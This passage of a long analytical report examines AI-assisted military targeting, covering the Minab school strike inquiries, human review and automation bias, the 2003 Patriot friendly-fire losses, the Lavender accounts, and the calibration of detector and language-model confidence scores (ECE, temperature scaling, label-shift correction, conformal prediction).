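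Reports also differ on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that the model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. CBS News could not verify whether anyone used Claude in the strike on the school.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Several news organisations may have spoken to the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The evidence that the building had been converted is stronger, because journalists examined the satellite images themselves. The report that warnings were bypassed comes from three CNN sources. The claim of overreliance on AI comes from officials' descriptions of a review that nobody outside the government has been able to read. That claim is plausible, but the evidence for the old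 label is much stronger.

### Where the inquiries stand

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. A third stage, in which analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July, Cohen reports. A US official told him that a separate investigation under a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage. Another source said both could have happened at the same time.

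The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. Central Command restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although, according to Cohen's sources, the material could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes in the strikes they were still launching. The US official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and needed further examination. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. In the summer, Trump was still saying he did not think the United States was responsible.

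In a report published on 17 September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure of target verification, but thinks it could have made a more convincing case. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

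In March, Just Security argued that attempts to hold commanders criminally responsible were unlikely to succeed without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. CNN later reported evidence of a warning, but it was about the age of the data. No public evidence shows that the commanders knew of the 2019 note.

As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and the role of AI was still unresolved, according to EconoTimes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said the same day that he believed a human had made the final decision.

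Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any mismatch. Such a check could have flagged the school because it uses evidence from outside the target database. An AI check limited to the database would have had nothing to contradict the record of a military building next to a naval base.

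## Can the person who authorises a strike catch the error?

A human reviewer can stop a wrongful strike only by disagreeing with the software and acting on that disagreement. To do so, the reviewer needs information the software did not use, enough time to examine it, and the freedom to refuse the strike.

Of the detector's 585 alerts in the province with 10,000 vehicles, only 90 (15.4%) were launchers. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of the real launchers. If the reviewer has a fresh photograph taken from the side and wrongly approves 10% of the false alerts, 81 launchers and about 50 other vehicles go forward, so 62% of the approved vehicles are launchers. A reviewer who sees only the drone's image, labelled "launcher", will probably mistake the same crane lorries for launchers as the detector did. If that reviewer approves 80% of the false alerts, 81 launchers and 396 other vehicles go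 forward, so only 17% of the approved vehicles are launchers, barely more than without a review.

Reviewing all 585 alerts takes 3.25 hours at 20 seconds each and 97.5 hours at ten minutes each. The longer review would fill about eight twelve-hour shifts, by which time many of the vehicles would have moved. When nobody is under attack, a missed launcher is usually the lesser error, so staff could save time by using the 20-second look only to reject alerts. If that look removed 400 of the 495 false alerts and kept every launcher, reviewing the other 185 alerts for ten minutes each would take about 31 hours.

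The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive button press, but it is too short to consult a second source.

The freedom to refuse depends partly on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army psychologist John Hawley, explains that the Patriot missile system can either wait for an operator's approval to fire or, in automatic mode, fire unless somebody stops it. An operator who hesitates prevents a launch in the first case but allows one in the second. Reviewers are also likely to approve doubtful cases if their orders require them to justify every refusal but no approvals.

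For these reasons, CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, argued from recent operations that human control over the trigger pull alone would not adequately protect civilians. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

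### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the shooting down of Iran Air 655 as a case of aversion, because the crew of the Vincennes rejected correct output from the Aegis system. But the crew also had a military code that an operator had wrongly attached to the airliner, so they were not simply trusting their own judgment over the system's output.

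Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on these tendencies in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right.

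People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgment among those who know more. But a changed answer can be a correction or a mistake, so these rates alone don't show who relied on the AI too much.

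Kahn and colleagues looked at the mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
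| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second and third rows are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model predicts that the public would follow it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' advantage does not seem to come only from being better at recognising aircraft.

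Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion, but their conclusion that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups is doubtful. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are almost exactly what we would expect from all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed. Many of the people in the third row had therefore probably been right from the start and had nothing to correct. The second row is more reliable, because people can switch to the AI's wrong answer only if they first disagreed with it.

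The cadets' result is encouraging, but the experiment does not show that their training caused it. The cadets volunteered, had more experience with AI than the public, and took the survey three years later. The public scored 52% on clear practice pictures, with no time limit and only two answers to choose from. That is barely better than guessing, which suggests that many participants had not understood the task or were not trying.

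The AI's advice was also easier to check than it would be for most real targets. In the easier rounds, participants could compare it with a guide to the aircraft's features. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst usually sees an object already labelled. And the AI was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People may therefore find it harder to catch the rare errors of a targeting system that is nearly always right.

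### Does it help to show uncertainty?

In principle, showing the software's uncertainty lets a reviewer rely on it only where it is reliable. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time on half the cases and 60% on the other half, while a reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time on both halves. A reviewer who always follows the software will be right 75% of the time, no better than working alone. If the display correctly shows which cases are which, the reviewer can follow the software on the first half and use independent judgment on the second, and will be right 82.5% of the time.

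In the closest evidence from the two aircraft experiments, participants read that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training" and that others were still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The comparable public changed their answers at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. In the full nine-country sample, the stronger label raised switching on an AI's advice by only about 1.7 percentage points.

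The cadets used information about reliability, but the experiment could not show that this improved their decisions. The researchers assigned the labels independently of whether the advice was right, so the cadets did not become more accurate by following the well-tested adviser more often. The labels also described the adviser in general, not which particular aircraft it was unsure about. With a warning such as "the tail is hidden in this image", a reviewer would know what to check.

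Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The same research found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output for themselves. One way to encourage this is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's label, as the participants in these experiments did.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

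Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the first two weeks of the Iraq war, killing three airmen. In both cases people could have prevented the launch.

The first was the British Tornado that a battery in Kuwait took for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The jet's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent towards its base. The battery's encrypted identification query worked, but the jet did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition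 aircraft used.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile was coming at them.

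The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also found that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes. The crew had formal authority to hold fire, but they had little time to decide, their doctrine favoured firing, and they had almost no evidence from outside their own battery.

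On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. Both batteries and the command centre became "increasingly confident" from these reports that they were seeing the same hostile missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors.

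Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then, he says, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Because there was no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the jet.

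Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 CNA study for a third version, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, and the question cannot be settled from the public summaries. No account describes anyone checking the supposed missile against a source outside the Patriot units. If Hawley is right, the precaution failed because the same order could mean "get ready" or "fire", depending on a setting that the officer had not kept in mind.

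An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action, according to The Washington Post.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The two losses amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very rare misidentification could account for a large share of the engagements.

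The board nevertheless called the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. The board judged that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. By the time of the Brookings article, the Army allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, though they still typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The manual rule would not by itself have saved the two lost jets, because the Patriot had classified both as missiles.

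### Lavender

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system concerns people on a target list, whom reviewers usually have more time to check. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to extracts in Longreads (2024), the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists early in the war. One officer said reviewers often spent about "20 seconds" on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

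That figure apparently came from a test. According to the +972 article, reposted by iSideWith, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender about two weeks into the war. They found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then authorised its wider use.

An estimate from a random sample of 300 would normally be within about three or four percentage points of the true figure, if the staff judged each case correctly. But the result applies only to the kind of list they sampled. If the army later lowered the threshold to get more names, a larger share would probably be wrong. Affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

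If the officers' accounts are right, the 20-second check that a target was male did little to reduce the error, because being male is very weak evidence that someone is a militant. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, 90 of whom are men. Confirming that each target is male removes the ten women and leaves 90 errors among 990 people, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.1%.

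The IDF, Israel's military, denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The +972 article does not name its sources, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

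The denial is compatible with part of the officers' account, because a rule requiring independent examination does not show how long analysts spent on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Records of what reviewers opened, how long they spent and how often they rejected a target could settle much of the dispute, but these records are not public.

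If Kahn and colleagues are right, careful reviewers would not have solved the whole problem. If the confidence is calibrated, a commander who accepts 90% confidence accepts that about one target in ten may be the wrong person. Reviewers can reduce that share only if they look for new evidence and commanders allow them to reject targets that meet the 90% standard.

### Training and faster analysis

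Trained people with good software can plausibly make fewer errors than people working alone. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Software can also free up time for checking. If an analyst has an hour for each target and spends 50 minutes gathering records, ten minutes remain to check them. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the analyst has 55 minutes to check.

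But commanders may use the saved time to get more targets. If they ask for four targets an hour, each still gets five minutes of gathering and ten of checking. The error rate stays the same, so four times as many wrong targets get through. Whether faster analysis protects civilians therefore depends on how commanders use the time it saves.

Training can also leave operators poorly prepared to catch errors. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing which said that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of other aircraft. Hawley describes training built on "rote drills" instead of problem-solving. He recommends giving trainees difficult cases so they learn from experience where the system fails. His research team also advised the Army to re-examine how much expertise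 a Patriot crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two losses to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, Hawley writes, training was not much longer, operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests that departed from the script. An Army general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that any crew can stay alert through it.

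Training makes a reviewer more willing and able to question the software, but it cannot supply missing evidence. The cadets had a guide that showed the right answer, but the people who fired on the Tornado had no wider view of the airspace, and those who reviewed the Minab school's entry had a label and an old image that seemed to agree. For planned strikes, it would probably help most to give reviewers a source from outside the target file and enough time to read it. On the Gettysburg in 2024, a call to the carrier's controllers might have been enough to catch the error.

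In air defence, operators may have no time to check a target before firing. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm them, and that high automation is then necessary. Commanders therefore have to do most of the checking in advance, by narrowing the criteria for what counts as a missile, testing the identification equipment, and deciding when crews may switch to automatic mode and when they must switch back.

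## When can a confidence score be trusted?

A reviewer's trust in a "90%" beside a target should depend on how the software calculated the score and on whether anyone has checked how often identifications with such scores were correct in similar conditions.

### Where the number comes from

Most image classifiers compute a raw score, or logit, for every label on their list. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers that add up to 1:

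pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the lorry on the country road gets logits of 2.40 for "military vehicle", 2.08 for "civilian vehicle" and 0 for "something else". The exponentials are about 11, 8 and 1, so the outputs are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. They measure how well the image fits each label compared with the others on the list, based on the model's training. They would add up to 1 even if the model usually chose the wrong label.

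Engineers can also train several models from different random starting points and average their outputs. The spread of those outputs indicates how much the answer depends on chance differences in training. But models trained on the same pictures can all make the same mistake.

A language model that summarises a target file can state its confidence as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this percentage is itself generated text, and argues that such models learn how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. Language models also compute internal probabilities for each piece of text they write. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), companies often withhold these probabilities from outside users, and training on human feedback can distort them.

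### Unclear images and missing examples

If a launcher and a lorry carrying drainpipes produce the same sixteen-pixel blur, a million more training pictures at that resolution would not help a model tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty in the data. Probasco and colleagues illustrate it with a fair coin. Many flips establish that the chance of heads is 50% without helping anyone predict the next flip. A sharper image or a different sensor could still distinguish the launcher from the lorry.

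Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training, and more examples can reduce it. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* asks how many children wielding sticks, if any, were in the training data of a system that has to tell sticks from guns.

The two kinds can produce the same average score. Suppose four models estimate the chance that an object is a launcher:

| Object | The four estimates | Average | Uncertainty within the models | Uncertainty from disagreement |
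| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred lorry | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Well-drilling rig | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The table gives uncertainty as entropy, which for two labels is 1 bit at even odds and 0 at certainty. The last column shows how much the four models disagree, calculated as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. An analyst who sees only a score of 0.50 can't tell whether to get a sharper image, as for the lorry, or to ask someone who knows what a drilling rig looks like. If all four models gave the rig 0.95, the disagreement would be zero even though none of them had trained on one. Engineers therefore also need a way to detect unfamiliar inputs directly.

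### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

Pr(the label is right | the stated confidence is p) = p

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Engineers sort its answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

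ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI language model, to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then had it try to resolve them (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained, and the model had resolved nine of them.

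| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Share resolved | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.010 |

The top row, for example, contributes 42/87 × (0.525 − 0.048) = 0.230. Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.513, so the model's confidence was on average 51 percentage points too high. Its ranking was still useful, because a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time. Scores like these could help a targeting staff decide which files to examine first, but would badly mislead anyone who read them as the chance of being right.

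A low ECE does not make a model useful. A program that gave each of the province's 10,000 vehicles a 1% chance of being a launcher would have an ECE of zero but could not tell launchers from other vehicles. Because ECE is an average over all detections, it can also be low when the high scores are far off. Suppose a detector produces 9,500 detections with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are right, and 500 with a confidence of 0.90, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 500/10,000 × 0.30 = 0.015, but 40% of its high-confidence detections are wrong.

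### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. With two labels, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19:1, so a T of 2 lowers the odds to √19:1, or about 4.4:1, which is a confidence of 81%. Engineers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability on labelled examples the model did not train on.

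Dividing by T keeps the labels in the same order, so the model makes the same mistakes with different confidence. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, replaces each score with the success rate observed for similar scores, but never gives a higher score a lower rate. Kuzucu et al. (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that corrections of this kind, which are made after training and need little computation, worked better for object detectors than recent methods that build calibration into training.

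With two labels, temperature scaling also cannot lower the favoured label's score below 50%, however high T is. It therefore cannot correct a 95% score to 15%, though a change in the base rate can require a correction that large.

### When launchers are rarer than in the test

A flag from the province detector has a likelihood ratio of 18 in both the test set and the province. But 94.7% of flags are correct in the test set, which is half launchers, and only 15.4% are correct in the province, where 1% of vehicles are launchers. Software that shows "94.7%" beside each flag is therefore calibrated in the test and badly overconfident in the field.

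Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard correction, which he credits to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues:

c′ = (q/p)c / [(q/p)c + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))(1 − c)]

Here c is the original confidence that the object is a launcher, c′ is the corrected confidence, p is the base rate of launchers in the test data, and q is their base rate in the field. For the flag, (0.01/0.5) × 0.947 is 0.0189 and (0.99/0.5) × 0.053 is about 0.104, so c′ is 0.0189/(0.0189 + 0.104), or 15.4%.

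To use the formula, engineers must know p and q, and the original score must be calibrated at p. They must also assume label shift, which means only the proportions of launchers and other vehicles have changed. Launchers in the province must look like those in the test, and the other vehicles must look like the test's other vehicles. If the province has more crane lorries, or snow covers everything, the formula gives the wrong answer even if q is correct.

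The correction carries over any error in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the error stays the same size in log-odds, although it may grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose the flag's true likelihood ratio is 9 instead of 18. In the test set, the software then shows 94.7% when the true probability is 90%, which looks like a minor error. In the province, the corrected score is 15.4%, nearly double the true probability of 8.3%.

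Many different adjustments to the scores produce the same average, as Tasche explains, so knowing the field base rate is not enough to choose the right one. In the test set, an unflagged vehicle has a 9.5% chance of being a launcher. Engineers could multiply every score by 0.069, which gives 6.5% for flagged vehicles and 0.66% for the rest, or they could use the formula, which gives 15.4% and 0.11%. Both sets of scores average 1% across the province. The formula is right here because the example assumes label shift, but nobody can confirm that assumption from the average.

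Engineers can estimate q without labels from the share of vehicles that the detector flags. If the detector flags 585 of 10,000, then

q = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%

When targets are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort this estimate. If the false-alarm rate in the province is really 6%, the detector flags 6.84% of vehicles, and the formula puts the base rate at 2.2%, more than twice the true figure. The software would then show a 28% chance that a flagged vehicle is a target, when the true chance is 13%.

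A common alternative, also from Saerens and colleagues, starts from the training proportions, corrects every score, averages the corrected scores to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions stop changing. It needs well-calibrated probabilities for all the labels. Temperature scaling may not provide them, since *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that it left a systematic bias in the average proportions. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) needs a weaker form of calibration. It starts with the most confident predictions and works down to the least confident, updating the proportions after each. It did better than the older method on two standard sets of small images, of handwritten digits and everyday objects. It still assumes that the classifier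 is fairly accurate and that each type of object looks the same as it did in training, so those results are little evidence of how well it would work for finding one launcher among a hundred camouflaged vehicles.

### When the images change

The Air Force target-recognition program that Major General Simpson described in 2021 is a well-known military example of misplaced confidence. After a change of sensor cut its accuracy to about 25%, it was still "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him. An officer who relied on that 90% would expect one wrong answer in ten and get seven or eight. The test is old and, because Simpson gave round figures and no sample size, only anecdotal. Still, checking the program's answers on just twenty labelled images from the new sensor would have exposed the problem, because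 about five would have been right where the scores implied eighteen.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale with aerial and satellite images. They tested classifiers built on 16 pretrained image models. On clean images, the classifiers were about 84% accurate, with an ECE under 0.04. Adding artificial cloud reduced accuracy to 34% at the middle of five severity levels and to 15% at the highest, and almost every classifier became overconfident.

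Temperature scaling did not help. The researchers fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as a developer with no cloudy images would have to. For the models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, ECE under the middle level of cloud was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. The clean scores were already close to calibrated, so the fitted temperature was probably near 1 and changed little. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat, but it made one model's calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Another type of classifier roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

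Corrections worked better where the original scores were poor. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, calibrated two detectors for self-driving cars on ordinary data and then tested them on data with simulated faults and bad weather. One detector uses cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points:

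| Detector and data | Uncorrected | One temperature for all classes | Isotonic regression for each class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera, ordinary | 8.6 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| Lidar, ordinary | 15.5 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| Lidar, corrupted | 22.5 | 15.8 | 7.1 |

On corrupted data, isotonic regression for each class removed over 40% of the camera detector's calibration error and about two-thirds of the lidar detector's. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the standard corrections do little better than no correction on such data, which fits their result for a single temperature on the camera detector but not these results. The error remaining after isotonic regression was still two to four times as large as on ordinary data. The researchers' method also adjusts each score by how closely the object's internal features resemble those in training. Combined with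 isotonic regression, it lowered the corrupted-data errors only slightly, to 7.2 and 6.9. It helped more when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

Some detectors seem to stay well calibrated in bad weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. For another detector, DETR, it rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

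A low overall ECE does not guarantee that a particular kind of alert is right. The share of YOLO11m's truck detections that were right fell from 67% in clear daylight to 13% at night, although its overall ECE at night was 0.014. The 13% is imprecise because the night images contained only 22 labelled trucks. The detectors also missed more objects at night, and ECE does not count missed objects.

A threshold set on these scores under one set of conditions can also produce more false alarms under another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a small YOLO detector to find missing people in aerial photographs of mountains. They set its threshold at one location to produce a chosen number of false alarms per image, then used the same threshold at other locations. There, the detector from one training run raised 1.7 times as many false alarms as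 intended, and the detector from another run of the same method raised more than three times as many. If the province detector's 5% false-alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.7, the share of its alerts that are right would drop from 15.4% to 9.7%. If the rate rose by a factor of 3.4, the share would drop to 5.1%.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of such detectors, notes that recalibrating for a new place is hard without labelled examples from it. Even with those examples, recalibration may only make the confidence scores reflect the detector's poor performance, without improving it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites tests in which isotonic regression improved calibration in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Recalibration is still useful because a reviewer who sees a score of 25% instead of 90% has a reason to stop.

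### What a language model's percentage is worth

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the 15 did worse than guessing. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones, though the mathematical test by Khaitan and colleagues suggests that overconfidence on hard problems has persisted.

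On some tasks, confidence scores are useless even for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on attributing answers to authors by age. For five of them, answers given with higher stated confidence were no more likely to be right, or were less likely. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a score depended mainly on which model gave it. A staff that uses a language model to summarise target files would have to check its calibration on such files, because good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over.

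### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The model itself can be badly calibrated. The method needs labelled examples that the model did not train on:

1. Take 99 labelled vehicles and record the probability that the model gave to each one's true label.
2. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and find the 90th. Suppose it is 0.30.
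3. For a new vehicle, keep every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

The lorry with scores of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets the set "military vehicle or civilian vehicle", so the reviewer sees the civilian alternative. A display of only the top label would have omitted it. A vehicle scored 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02 gets the single label "military vehicle".

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old vehicles and the new one is equally likely. The new vehicle's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the top 90 and therefore in the set. In general, with n labelled examples and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the probability ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

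The 90% is an average over all vehicles. If 900 of 1,000 vehicles are military and 100 are civilian, the sets could include the true label for every military vehicle and for no civilian one, and still reach 90%. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each label, which also keeps the guarantee valid when only the mix of military and civilian vehicles changes. But this requires enough examples of each label. With fewer than 99 labelled civilian vehicles, engineers can guarantee that "civilian vehicle" stays in the set for 99% of civilian vehicles only by including that label every time.

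The guarantee can also fail when only some of the sets are selected. Suppose the sets for 100 of 1,000 vehicles miss the true label, and staff put the 300 vehicles whose set contains only "military vehicle" on a target list. All 100 misses could be among those 300, making a third of the list wrong. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) presents a method for controlling the error rate among the selected sets. It also covers models trained on data with a different base rate, provided that the calibration examples match the new cases.

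If the calibration examples do not match the new cases, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose engineers set the cut-off of 0.30 using summer images, and the model then gives the true label a score of at least 0.30 in only 60% of snowy images. The sets will contain the true label 60% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%. An enemy who changes camouflage can have the same effect. Careless sampling can too, since 99 video frames of one parked lorry provide little more information than one. New labelled examples restore the guarantee, but someone must first identify each vehicle in them. Staff planning strikes may have time for that, but an air-defence crew can't do it during an engagement.

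## Can a system tell that an input is unlike its training data?

Out-of-distribution checks work well on very strange inputs, such as a frame of static, and much less well on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. The classifier can also classify a strange input correctly.

### New conditions and new classes

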